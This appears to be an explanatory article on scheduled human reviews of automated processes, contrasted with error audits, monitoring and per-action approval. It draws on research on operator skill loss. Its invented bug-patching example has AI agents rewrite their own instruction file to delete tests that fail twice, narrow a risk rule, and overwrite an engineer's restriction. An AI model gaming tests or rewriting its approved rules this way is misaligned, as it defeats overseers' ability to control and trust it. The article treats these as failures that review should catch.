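# Periodic Human Review of Running Automated Processes

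## What a periodic review is, and how it differs from error auditing and monitoring

A periodic human review of an automated process is a scheduled examination of one that is already running. People trace the process from its inputs to its effects on the world, and they test whether they can still explain, change and stop it. Reviews are scheduled because people have little reason to look at a process that works. Engineers build it, watch it closely for a few weeks and move on to something else. A year later it still runs, but the people listed as responsible for it may no longer know what it does, because understanding fades when nobody uses it. Regulators in several industries require reviews of this general kind. Companies now have the same need when they hand long stretches of work to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out actions by themselves.

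An automated process is a series of steps that software or AI agents carry out repeatedly without a person acting at each step. One example is a nightly payroll run. Another is the research system in *XScientist* (2026), which runs in the background for long periods, takes sources from a queue, writes daily reports on its work, and uses the results of earlier cycles to decide what to schedule next. The operators of a process are the people responsible for it while it runs. Their organisation expects them to be able to understand, change and halt it. After a year or two of staff turnover, they are often not the people who built it.

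### An invented example

The team described here is invented, and it will serve as the running example. A software company receives bug reports from its users, and AI agents deal with them in twelve steps. The agents:

1. collect new reports;
2. discard duplicates;
3. reproduce the fault;
4. find the code responsible;
5. write a patch (a small change to the code);
6. write tests for the patch;
7. run the tests;
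8. have a second agent criticise the patch;
9. rate the patch as low-risk or not;
10. merge low-risk patches into the product's code, and put the rest in a queue for a person;
11. release the merged patches to users;
12. edit their own instruction file in the light of what went wrong.

About 120 low-risk patches go through each day, which makes 10,800 in 90 days. Three engineers own the process.

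The instruction file is a text document that the agents read at the start of every job, with rules such as which parts of the code count as low-risk. Because the agents are allowed to edit it, the process running on day 90 can differ from the one the engineers approved on day 1, even though no person decided to change it. This is an example of drift, the gradual departure of a running process from its original purpose or from its process map, the written description of its steps, inputs, permissions, dependencies, outputs and owners. Agents that edit their own instructions speed up drift, but it often happens without them, such as when a supplier changes a data format or a colleague widens a permission for one afternoon and forgets to narrow it again.

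### What it takes to understand, change and halt a process

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to track how far AI companies have automated their own research. It defines an actor's oversight of the research process as the extent to which they understand it and exercise informed control over it to get the outputs they want. An engineer who could explain all twelve steps of the patch process but never intervenes falls short of this, and so does one who changes settings without knowing what they do. The paper is about AI research, but its definition of oversight isn't specific to that subject.

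They also separate the capacity for oversight (expertise, staff time, tools) from the oversight that people actually achieve, because an organisation can have the capacity and still not use it, either to save money or through neglect. They are ultimately concerned with the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight a process needs and how much it gets. A periodic review tests an organisation's capacity and, for a few days each quarter, makes people use it.

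It helps to review the ability to change a process separately from the ability to halt it, because either can fail while the other works. The three engineers might have a working stop command but not know how to tighten the low-risk rule without breaking something else. Or they might edit the rule every week and then discover, when something goes wrong, that they have no way to stop the agents.

Understanding here means having an accurate mental model, which is a set of beliefs about how the process works that an operator can use to predict and explain what it does. The practical test is to ask an engineer what will happen to a new bug report at each step, then compare the answer with the trace, the full record of one case from input to final effect. An engineer who can recite the process map but predicts the trace incorrectly no longer understands the process.

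*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes something close to an oral examination for AI research teams. A team must have thorough knowledge of a contribution's design, its implementation and the process behind it, and good familiarity with its results. The team does not have to explain the insides of a model beyond what the field understands. For every important aspect, at least one responsible person must be able to answer, and an AI assistant may help find documents but may not supply the answer. The same standard seems sensible for the patch process. The engineers should be able to say why a given patch got a low-risk rating by pointing to the rule and the facts that met it, but they need not explain the neural network that wrote the patch.

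To change a process, an operator needs permission to edit it and has to know which file or setting governs the behaviour, what else depends on it, how to test the change safely, and how to undo it if it goes wrong. The change also has to last. Suppose an engineer with write access adds a line to the instruction file that forbids automatic patches to the login code, but the agents rewrite that line the same night while tidying the file, and the process continues as before. A change drill, in which an operator makes a small real change and checks that it takes effect and stays in effect, would reveal this problem.

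Halting an automated process is harder than it looks. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models build, defend and test, calls for a tested halt that people can carry out within the "consequence horizon", meaning before the harm arrives. The evidence it calls for is a log of halt exercises and the time a stop took in them. This requirement matters when volume is high. If 120 patches are spread evenly over a day, five merge every hour, and a stop that takes four hours to work lets twenty more through.

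A stop's effect also depends on where in the chain it acts. Halting the agents that write patches does not keep already merged patches from reaching users. The operators in *XScientist* can pause the system or have it stop after the current cycle. Finishing the cycle is reasonable for a research run, but not for a process that is doing damage mid-cycle. Operators also need a manual fallback, which is a way to do the work, or let it wait safely, while the process is stopped. Without one, they may not use a working stop command because they know that stopping means 120 unanswered bugs a day. A halt drill, which is a rehearsed stop that is timed and followed by a restart, tests both the command and the fallback.

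*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) relies on an analysis by Sterz and colleagues, who hold that an overseer is effective only with causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The first two correspond roughly to control and understanding in the definition by Chan and colleagues. The other two go beyond that definition and concern whether the overseer stays attentive and wants to do the job properly. A periodic review is weak evidence on both, because it can show that an engineer is able to stop the process during a drill, but not whether she would stop it late on a Friday with a customer waiting for the release.

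### Three checks compared

Organisations that run automated processes usually already have two other checks, error audits and continuous monitoring, and either is easily mistaken for a periodic review. An error audit compares a sample of outputs or records with a standard, to find mistakes or estimate how common they are. In continuous monitoring, people or software watch chosen signals while the process runs, and an alarm is raised when a signal passes its limit.

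| | Periodic review | Error audit | Continuous monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do the operators still understand the whole process, and can they change and halt it? | How many outputs are wrong, and which ones? | Has a chosen signal passed its limit? |
| What it examines | The whole chain with its permissions and dependencies, and the operators' own grasp of it | A sample of finished outputs or records | Selected measurements, such as failures, delays and cost |
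| When | At set intervals, for example every 90 days | After the outputs exist, at intervals or on demand | All the time |
| What it produces | A corrected process map, results of the drills, a decision on whether the process continues | An estimated error rate and a list of mistakes | Alarms and a running record |
| What it misses | Rare errors, and whatever breaks between two reviews | Whether anyone could explain, change or stop the process | Whatever nobody chose to measure |
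| In the patch process | Follow 30 patches from bug report to release, change one rule, stop the agents | Re-examine about 1,520 merged patches | Sound an alarm when engineers have to undo more than a set share of a day's patches |

Monitoring is by far the fastest of these checks, and quarterly checks cannot replace it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring as the ongoing observation of a system's behaviour and outputs against benchmarks, such as pre-defined performance thresholds. Someone therefore has to decide beforehand which quantities to track and what limits are acceptable, and a fault that changes none of those quantities will not trigger an alarm.

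Failures can go unnoticed even in well-run operations. The *GstLAL O4 Online Results Paper* (2026) describes an online analysis that searches for gravitational waves in detector data as they arrive. Its operators found that jobs could stall, or error states persist, without generating any alert. They call these silent failures, and they built a tool named Sherlog that scans for them every day. The operators can extend Sherlog to recognise a new kind of failure automatically, but somebody must first identify that failure by other means.

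Suppose the engineers monitor the patch process by tracking the number of merges, the cost of the agents and the share of patches that pass their tests. In week five, after losing time to a handful of unreliable tests, the agents add a rule to their instruction file to delete any test that fails twice. The pass rate rises, merges continue at 120 a day and costs fall slightly, so every measure on the dashboard looks as good as before or better. Nobody had thought to set an alarm on deleted tests, which would have caught the change on the first day.

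An error audit has a better chance here, since auditors look at the patches themselves. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends reviewing a sample of the cases that automatic checks did not flag, to estimate how many bad ones slip past, and notes that such audits do not require a person to look at every action. In the patch process, those cases are the patches rated low-risk. (A company also performs an error audit in this sense when it uses a random sample to compute the share of AI-generated outputs with defects, one of the metrics that Chan and colleagues propose.) Auditors who examined enough low-risk patches from before and after week five would probably notice more faults in the later ones. They could measure the increase and perhaps suspect that something had changed, but they would not see the instruction file, because their sample contains only patches.

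In a worse case, an error audit can pass every output of a process that nobody could stop, because auditing outputs doesn't involve checking whether anyone can stop the process. Suppose every patch in the sample is correct, but the only engineer who could revoke the agents' access left in March, and the stop command points to a server the company has since switched off. The audit would accurately report no errors. Gaube and colleagues warn more generally that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm without the means to do it, which creates an illusion of control.

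Writers use the word "audit" for quite different things. The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose examine the development team's understanding rather than its errors, so a team can fail even if its code is flawless. This makes a comprehension audit much closer to a periodic review than to an error audit. But a comprehension audit covers one piece of research work. The auditors ask what the team understood when they approved it, and discount anything the team learned afterwards. A periodic review covers the whole running process and tests what the operators understand today, by having them change and stop the process as well as talk about it. Bodkin and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, no earlier audit scheme tests the understanding of the people involved. The broadest scheme they found includes staff interviews, but these are meant to find out how the work is done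 in practice.

### What 1,520 patches show, and what 30 show

The difference between an error audit and a periodic review is plainest in the sample each one needs. Say the engineers want to know the share of faulty patches among the quarter's 10,800. They expect about 1%, and they want to be within half a percentage point of the truth with 95% confidence. The usual formula for the sample size is

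n = z² × p × (1 − p) / e²

where p is the expected error rate, e is the margin, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.01 and e = 0.005 it gives 3.84 × 0.0099 / 0.000025, or about 1,520 patches. (The formula assumes an unlimited supply. Correcting for a total of only 10,800 brings the number down to roughly 1,330.) At ten minutes a patch, 1,520 patches take about 250 hours, more than six weeks of one engineer's time. Greater precision gets expensive quickly, because halving the margin quadruples the sample. In return the engineers would learn that the quarter's faulty patches number somewhere between about 54 and 162, which is worth knowing if they have to decide whether automatic merging is acceptable at all.

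A review that follows 30 cases cannot deliver anything like that. Suppose the reviewers draw 30 patches at random from the whole quarter and find no errors. If the true error rate were 9.5%, they would still get this result about 5% of the time (0.905^30 ≈ 0.05). At 95% confidence, they can therefore say only that the rate is probably below about 10%, so a thousand patches could still be faulty. If the true rate is 1%, 30 random patches will contain no errors about 74% of the time. Bodkin and colleagues similarly calculate for their own audits that if one contribution in ten would fail, 22 randomly chosen audits give a 90% chance of catching at least one failure, and 44 give a 99% chance.

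Even the weak claim about 10% depends on random selection. If reviewers take 30 patches from last Tuesday, the result applies only to that day. If they deliberately pick cases that took unusual routes through the process, the arithmetic doesn't apply at all. A review's statement that "we followed thirty cases and found no errors" is therefore almost no evidence of quality.

A sample of 30 is still useful because many of the facts operators need are about the process. These facts recur in case after case, and they are not estimates, so finding them does not require a large sample. For example, a reviewer who follows one patch from a later week, and asks at the seventh step where the missing test went, finds the line about deleting tests in the instruction file. She does not need a second patch to know that the line exists, that agents wrote it, or that it has applied to every job since week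 five. The same patch may show her which account the agents use to merge code, and whether the second agent's criticism ever changes anything or just gets filed.

Thirty cases also cover the common routes through the process reasonably well. If one patch in ten takes a particular side branch, a random sample of 30 will include at least one such patch about 96% of the time. For a branch that one patch in a hundred takes, the chance drops to 26%, so it makes sense to look for rare branches deliberately.

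The review and the audit find different problems, so the patch process needs both. A reviewer who follows 30 patches can ask who wrote the rule that let them through, which an auditor reading 1,520 finished patches has no particular reason to do. But the reviewer will not find out from those 30 that 1 patch in 100 is bad, so the audit is needed to measure the error rate. The process also needs monitoring to detect when something simply breaks.

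### Approving single actions

Approval of individual actions is often treated as review, but it differs from periodic review, error auditing and monitoring. A person approves or rejects one proposed action before it takes effect. In the patch process, a person does this for the patches that the agents did not rate as low-risk.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes two human roles by what would happen without the person. A person is a "gate" if no decision can take effect until they contribute, and a "switch" if the process runs by default and they can step in from outside. Periodic inspection is a delayed kind of switch, which the paper calls asynchronous, in which a person goes through daily logs or weekly audits and then adjusts what the system will do in future. Decisions already made stay as they are, so on this account a review on day 90 cannot fix any of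 the first 10,800 patches and can only improve later ones.

For Baum and Laux, the classification depends on whether someone can intervene before the output takes effect. If the company held all merged patches for a week and released them only after an engineer had looked through the batch, they would count the weekly inspection as a slower form of real-time oversight. A weekly schedule alone therefore doesn't establish whether a meeting is an approval step or a periodic review.

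*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers AI agents that manage computer networks, says an approver should see the exact change, its preconditions, the checks already completed, a plan for releasing it in stages, the conditions for undoing it, and pointers to the evidence. All of this information concerns the change under review, and none of it covers changes that never reached an approver. In the patch process, the risk rating at the ninth step determines which patches a person sees, so an engineer who works through the queue all year sees only the patches that the rating sent there. If the rating drifts, her queue gets shorter, which she could mistake for an improvement.

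Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, make a related complaint about the law. They define a "human in the loop" as an individual involved in a single, particular decision, because lawmakers tend to think of the role that way. They argue that this is the wrong frame and that regulators should attend to the combined system of people and machines. Their legal argument is based on case studies and does not measure how much approvers know about the systems they work in, but it fits the patch process well enough.

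Requiring people to approve every patch, even low-risk ones, would keep any from escaping review but could make the reviews worse. At 120 patches in an eight-hour day, a single engineer would have to review one every four minutes. If all three engineers shared the work, each would have to review one every twelve minutes, with no time left for other work. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) cautions that the quality of review can degrade when approval requests are too frequent or come under time pressure, and both would happen on this schedule.

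Having engineers approve or reject every patch would not give them control of the process either. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors distinguish people who only review a system from those who can intervene in it and those who have final authority over its actions. An approver has final authority over each patch, but she could reject every one and still have no way to stop the agents from writing more.

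## Why operators lose understanding of a process that runs well, and what restores it

An engineer can lose her understanding of the patch process in two ways. She can forget how it works because nothing makes her think about it any more, or her mental model can become outdated as the process gradually changes. Either way, she will give a wrong answer when a colleague asks what happens to a new bug report, and she may be completely confident in it.

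An old process map helps to distinguish drift in the process from forgetting, provided someone checked the map against a real trace when it was made. Suppose the team did that on day 1, and on day 90 an engineer predicts that the agents will repair any patch that fails the same test twice. If her prediction matches the day-1 map but not a new trace, she remembers correctly and the process has drifted. In this example it has, because the agents have been deleting such tests since week five. If the map and the new trace match each other but not her prediction, she has forgotten how the process works, or she joined the team later and never knew.

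Forgetting and drift need different remedies. A daily list of edits to the instruction file would have alerted the engineers to the deleted tests, but it wouldn't remind them how the agents recognise duplicate reports, because that rule hasn't changed since launch. Practising on a copy of the process from last spring would refresh what they once knew but wouldn't show them what has changed since.

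### What automation leaves for the operator

The classic account of why operators forget is Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process industries, where operators run a plant from a control room, and took some examples from aircraft cockpits. She defines an irony as a combination of circumstances that has the opposite result to the one people might expect. The five-page paper reports no new experiment, and she argues from other researchers' studies and what she knew of working plants.

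Her argument begins with the designer, who may regard the operator as unreliable and inefficient and therefore automate as much of the work as possible. But designers also make errors, which can be a major source of trouble once the plant is running. The designer also leaves the operator every task that he could not work out how to automate. These tasks form an arbitrary collection, and he may have given little thought to helping the operator do them.

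Automation leaves operators mostly with watching the system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. After a long spell of watching, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. If the plant then responds oddly, she can't easily tell whether something is wrong with it or she has misjudged her own action. People usually take over when something has already gone wrong, which is when they need more skill than usual and a lighter workload.

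Knowledge fades in a similar way, because how efficiently people retrieve it from long-term memory depends on how often they use it. Bainbridge gives the example of a school subject that someone passed an exam in and never thought about again. She adds that operators acquire this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it works. Trainees retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises, because they have no framework to fit it into and no practised way of recalling it on the job. She therefore worried that the automated plants of the early 1980s depended on the skills of the former manual operators who monitored them, and that later operators would have no chance to learn those skills.

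The patch process is in the same position if its three owners used to fix bugs by hand. They know which parts of the code break easily because they have broken them. An engineer who joins after the agents have taken over the work doesn't have that knowledge to lose. A low score on a test of her understanding would show that she had never learned the process, which is a different problem from forgetting it.

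Besides general knowledge of the plant, an operator needs to know what it is doing right now. Bainbridge points out that knowledge of the current state includes not just readings but also predictions and decisions that the operator has already made about the plant and will need again. This knowledge takes time to build up, so manual operators would come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to respond at once to an alarm has no time to do this, so she acts on very little information.

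Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happened. Operators therefore need an alarm system to detect abnormal conditions, and somebody has to notice when the alarm system itself fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also can't check in real time that a computer is following its rules, because it makes decisions faster than they can and takes more factors into account. They can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and there is no obvious reason to trust that judgement if the company automated the task because human judgement wasn't good enough.

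An operator who deals with alarms all day gets plenty of practice in thinking about the process. The most successful automated systems rarely need anyone to intervene, so Bainbridge says they may need the greatest investment in operator training. By this reasoning, three engineers who have to rescue the patch process every week are less likely to forget how it works than three whose process hasn't failed since spring.

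Not all of this carries over to software. Editing an instruction file doesn't require fine timing, so the decay of manual skill hardly matters. Bainbridge also grants that where a shutdown is simple and cheap, the straightforward solution is to make it automatic, and the patch process is closer to that case than an aircraft in flight is. But the engineers would still need to know the process to find out what went wrong before restarting it. The larger difference is drift, because the patch agents can rewrite their own instructions on any night, while Bainbridge's argument would hold even for a plant that never changed.

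Later writers have widened Bainbridge's argument. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, use "irony" for a solution that makes a problem bigger, and apply the idea to the standard remedies of human factors engineering, including training and procedures. For example, if engineers respond to every surprise by adding a page to the written instructions for handling faults, they get practice in following instructions. Bainbridge had already remarked that it is odd to train operators to follow instructions and then put them in the system to provide intelligence. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply her argument to AI agents and claim that oversight degrades the overseer.

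### What the documents leave out

Peter Naur, a Danish computer scientist, argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that a company can't make up for forgetting by writing everything down. He considered the main product of programming to be the understanding that programmers build up while they do it, which he called their theory. He regarded the program text and its documentation as secondary.

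Naur took this sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A person has a theory of some activity if she can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Knowing the general rules isn't enough. Someone who has the theory of Newton's mechanics must also see how it applies to pendulums and planets, and recognise other things in the world that resemble them. Naur thinks nobody can write down criteria for such resemblances, just as nobody can for the resemblance between two faces or two tunes. This is why he says no set of documents could contain a programmer's theory.

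According to Naur, the theory goes beyond the documents because it lets the programmer explain what each part of the program deals with in the world, explain why each part is the way it is, and see how a newly requested change resembles what the program already does, and so where it belongs. A missing theory does the most visible damage when someone changes the program. There are usually many correct ways to get the new behaviour, and some extend the design naturally while others are just stuck on to it. A programmer without the theory can't tell which are which, so the program decays a little with each change she makes.

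Naur supports this with two cases. In one, group A had written a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B had the full annotated program text, a good deal of written discussion of the design, and personal advice from group A, which also reviewed its design proposals. In several major instances, the proposals made no use of facilities that the compiler already had and the documentation discussed at length. They relied instead on additions that would have ruined the compiler's simplicity. Members of group A saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without guidance from group A. About ten years after that, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still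 visible but that a mass of additions had made it entirely ineffective.

The other case is a program of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production, which its producer adapted to each customer's site. The producer's fault-finders had worked with it full time for several years, since the design stage. They diagnosed faults almost entirely from what they already knew and from the annotated program text, and they couldn't imagine any further documentation that would help them. The programmers who ran the system at particular sites had its documentation and full guidance from the producer, but they still regularly got stuck. The fault-finders traced these problems to a poor understanding of the existing documents and resolved them easily.

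Two anecdotes without a comparison group are weak evidence. Naur either experienced these events or heard about them from people who had, and the compiler might have deteriorated over ten years even with group A available. The anecdotes are still good evidence that thorough documents and motivated readers can fall short. The stronger claim, that nobody could ever put a theory into words, depends on the argument about resemblances. Periodic review needs only the modest claim, which a reader can accept while rejecting the stronger one.

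Naur calls a program alive while a team that has its theory controls it, and dead once that team dissolves. A dead program can keep running and producing useful results, and its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. The patch process could be dead in this sense and still merge 120 patches a day. Naur calls it "strictly impossible" to rebuild a theory from documentation alone, but concedes that a new team will hardly ever have to. Even with more to work from, he expects the work to be costly and the rebuilt theory to fit the program imperfectly. He would prefer to discard the program text and let the new team solve the problem afresh.

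Naur's account assumes that people acquire the theory of a program by writing the program. When the agents add a line to their own instruction file, no person does that work. None of the three engineers ever knew why the process deletes tests that fail twice. The company could have the agents record a reason beside each edit, but by Naur's standard the engineers would have the theory only when they could answer questions that the recorded reason doesn't cover, such as whether the rule should apply to tests of the login code.

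### What sixteen airline pilots had kept

Neither Bainbridge nor Naur measured how much people lose. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US carriers in a flight simulator. The pilots averaged 17,844 flight hours, 73% of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and guides it along a route the crew enter in advance. The researchers varied the level of automation and scored the pilots' flying. About every two minutes, they also asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight.

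The pilots' manual flying skills had held up well. In one condition they flew without the autopilot or the flight director, an instrument that calculates which control movements to make. Only 2 of the 16 pilots said they ever practised this way, yet during arrival at the airport the group went off course in only 1 of 48 assignments. They strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 7 of 48, compared with 4 of 48 on full automation. Statistical tests found no significant effect of automation or recent practice in this phase.

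During an abandoned landing, pilots missed their assigned speed more often with partial automation than with none. They missed it in 12 of 32 cases when they steered by hand but left the flight director and automatic throttle on, compared with 2 of 32 when all the automation was off. Casner and colleagues attributed the errors in this phase to its hectic pace. For speed errors on arrival, they suspected either the automatic throttle or the pilots' understanding of how it behaves without the autopilot.

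The pilots did much worse at keeping track of the flight. In another part of the test they had to navigate by chart and radio beacon without the flight management computer, a skill none of them had been practising. All but one could still tune the beacon, so they hadn't forgotten how to use the equipment. But four pilots never set the final approach course printed on the chart. Seven misjudged the point for abandoning the landing by two nautical miles or more, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six failed to fly the published heading afterwards. Four failed to begin a descent to an altitude that they had read from the chart and said aloud. Only one of the 16 pilots made none of these errors.

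The researchers then switched off the system that warns of instrument failures, without telling the pilots, and introduced three faults.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Cross-checked other instruments | What followed | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 of 16 | 11 | 12 left the assigned altitude | 13 |
| Heading indicator skewed | 15 of 16 | 10 | 6 left the assigned heading | 9 |
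| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning | 15 |

Almost all the pilots noticed each fault, but many then failed to act on it. All five pilots who didn't look at another altimeter left their assigned altitude, and so did seven of the eleven who did look. When the stall warning first sounded, 14 pilots lowered the nose but only 5 added thrust. Half the pilots set off the warning four times or more, one of them 13 times. Pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues think the training may cover only a few familiar failures. If so, engineers who rehearse the same outage every quarter may learn to handle only that outage.

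Nobody had tested these pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, so Casner and colleagues infer that pilots who reported thorough early training but showed weak skills had lost them. For a direct measurement of forgetting, they cite an experiment published in 1971 by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, who trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. Well-learned hand-eye skills had declined surprisingly little, but cognitive skills, such as recalling the steps of a procedure, doing mental calculations and recognising abnormal situations, had deteriorated significantly.

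The 2014 study may also help explain why cognitive skills fade in people who fly every week. Pilots reported unrelated thoughts 20% of the time on full automation and 6.9% with the autopilot and flight director off. The researchers controlled the automation, so that difference is an experimental result. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56, but this finding is only observational. Casner and colleagues suspect that these pilots lost the skill because they had fallen out of the habit of following the flight. It is also possible that pilots with weaker skills find a flight harder to follow. With 16 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.09 to 0.83, so the true correlation could be anywhere from trivial to very strong.

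If software operators lose skills in the same pattern, the three engineers will still know a year from now how to open the instruction file and type the stop command, but they will have trouble saying where a given bug report is in the chain and what should happen to it next. They will notice an odd number on the dashboard but won't know whether the process or the dashboard is broken.

### Losing track within a single session

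People can lose track of an automated task long before they have had time to forget anything. Researchers showed this by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes decisions using coded knowledge, and then making the system fail. Participants who understood the current situation poorly took longer to decide what to do. Their understanding depended heavily on how much control they had kept during the task. The most likely explanation was that automation had left them passively receiving information instead of working with it.

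*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes an experiment in which 30 people did a simulated control task under different divisions of labour between person and computer. When the automation failed, people recovered less well if the computer had been carrying out the decisions for them. The patch agents carry out nearly everything, including the merge and the release, so the engineers are in a similar position to the people who recovered less well.

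Both are true experiments, since the researchers set the level of automation, but neither measured forgetting. The participants knew the task but lacked an up-to-date picture of it, which Bainbridge's manual operators got by coming in early. A review on day 90 can't supply that picture for day 130, but it can refresh the general knowledge an engineer would use to build the picture quickly when something goes wrong.

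### Handing the work back for a while

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if managers found that idea laughable, giving them time on a simulator. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested something similar in a flight simulation. In three 30-minute sessions, participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system handled engine status, and they had to notice when that system failed. In one group, everyone took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session and then gave it back. In another, only those whose monitoring had been poor took it over. Both arrangements improved monitoring.

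This is the most direct evidence here that a brief return to manual work helps people after they go back to watching. But the benefit was seen within a single short experiment, so we don't know whether it would last a week, let alone a quarter. Ten minutes of manual work might remind people how a healthy engine behaves, or it might only make them more alert. The reminder would help an engineer whose next close look at the patch process is three months away, but the alertness would be gone by the afternoon.

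Other ways of keeping people engaged have drawbacks. Adding artificial failures would give operators more to notice, but Bainbridge advises against it because they would stop trusting the system. Engineers could also make every decision in parallel with the agents, but Bainbridge cites a study in which computer assistance made overall performance worse, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. Casner and colleagues recommend either practicing cognitive skills more often or monitoring the automation more actively. They aren't sure the monitoring option is possible, given how hard people find it to keep their minds on a system that seldom fails. Practice doesn't require that sustained attention.

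None of these experiments involved people who looked after AI agents for months. Most lasted hours, and the one that lasted four months had no automation in it. The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* labels its sources by kind of evidence. It counts research on people and automation from outside network and IT operations as "transferred", to avoid presenting a principle from another field as already validated on a working agent. Under that rule, all the experimental evidence for reviewing the patch process is transferred. Naur's two cases at least come from software, but they concern programs that people wrote and changed themselves.

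### Why operators should predict before they look

On day 90, an engineer could refresh her knowledge by reading the process map, or she could write down from memory what the process does, predict what happened to a particular case, and check both against the trace. Reading is quicker and more comfortable, but what is known about memory and skill suggests that predicting works better. This is an inference, since no source discussed here compared the two methods in operators.

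Recalling information, which psychologists call retrieval practice, helps people retain it. An engineer who reads that the agents find duplicates by comparing error messages will probably agree, but neither she nor anyone else will learn whether she could have said so unprompted. If she has to produce the answer herself, she practices the recall she would need in an emergency. Bainbridge also mentions research showing that people remember data better the more they have processed it for meaning. She concluded, awkwardly for designers of control-room displays, that operators may learn little from a display so clear that they can take it in without thinking. A well-drawn process map could have the same defect.

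Predicting also exposes drift, which reading may hide. If nobody has updated the map since day 1, an engineer who studies it will become more confident in a mental model that is 90 days out of date. If someone has updated it, she'll learn the current rules but may not notice that they have changed.

Suppose she picks a recent bug report about invoices that show the wrong currency. Before opening the trace, she writes down what she expects at each of the twelve steps. She predicts that the patch will touch the billing code, so the agents will not rate it as low-risk and it will wait in the queue for a person. The trace shows that the agents merged and released it the same afternoon. To find out whether she misremembered the low-risk rule or the rule changed, she checks the day-1 map, which confirms that all billing patches used to go to a person. The instruction file's history shows that the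 agents narrowed the rule in week eight to the code that charges customers' cards. A colleague who had read only the updated map would have found the rule about card payments reasonable and not questioned it.

The trace is essential to this exercise because a prediction that nobody checks gives no feedback. Bainbridge argued that operators develop knowledge by using it and getting feedback on whether it worked. If an engineer reconstructs the process from memory in a meeting, colleagues with the same outdated mental model may simply agree.

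Naur's description of a theory suggests also asking her what each step is for, why the team chose the present rule over the alternatives, and where she would put a new requirement. For instance, if the company decided that patches to the billing code must never go out on the last day of the month, would she change the risk rating, the merge step or the release step, and what would happen to patches already waiting? No document covers this, so she can't recite the answer. Several answers would work, and a colleague who knows the design could tell her which one fits it.

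Unfamiliar failures are harder to prepare for because operators can't rehearse a fault no one has foreseen. Bainbridge advises teaching general strategies instead of specific responses, and training with rare events that the trainer knows about and the trainee doesn't. In the patch process, one engineer could choose an odd case from the past quarter and have the other two use only the bug report and the released patch to work out what happened.

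New engineers have no old mental model to compare with the trace, so their wrong predictions reveal little about drift, but the exercise helps them learn the process. Naur thought that a newcomer could acquire a program's theory only by working closely with people who already had it. If one of the original builders sits with the newcomer as she makes her predictions, he can explain why the step she got wrong works as it does. Once the last builder has left, she can still learn from a trace what the process did, but she has to work out the reasons herself.

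## Deciding who reviews, how often, and what brings a review forward

Engineers who predict what a process does and then check the trace learn from their wrong predictions, so they can't hand that work to somebody else. If the company hires consultants to follow 30 patches and write a report, on day 90 the consultants will understand the patch process better than the three engineers who receive the report.

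### Who takes part

All three engineers should take part, even if one of them could answer every question. Bodkin and colleagues pass a team if somebody on it can explain each important aspect, which makes sense for finished research, but a running process has to keep running after the people who look after it leave. If only one engineer knows how the agents recognise duplicate reports, nobody will know after she resigns, so the reviewers should write down every step that only one person could explain.

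Operators have trouble noticing what they take for granted, so the review also needs one person from outside the team. This could be an engineer from another product who can read the code and has never worked on this process. She might ask why the second agent's criticism has never stopped a patch, which the owners may have stopped wondering about months ago.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers become less careful as they get used to what they review. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined how people's reviews of code written by AI agents changed over time. Among reviewers whose approval rate moved by at least five percentage points, 65% approved more often over time and the rest less often. The effort they put into comments suggested habituation more than well-founded trust, and the paper suggests rotating reviewers. These people were approving individual changes, so an outsider who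 comes four times a year should habituate more slowly, but replacing her every year or so takes little effort.

Bodkin and colleagues want much more independence than one visiting colleague can provide. In their scheme, independent auditors choose the work, question the team and grade its understanding. A failing grade pauses the work, and any release that depends on it, until the team has corrected the failure. They expect the prospect of an audit to make people more careful, and cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automation.

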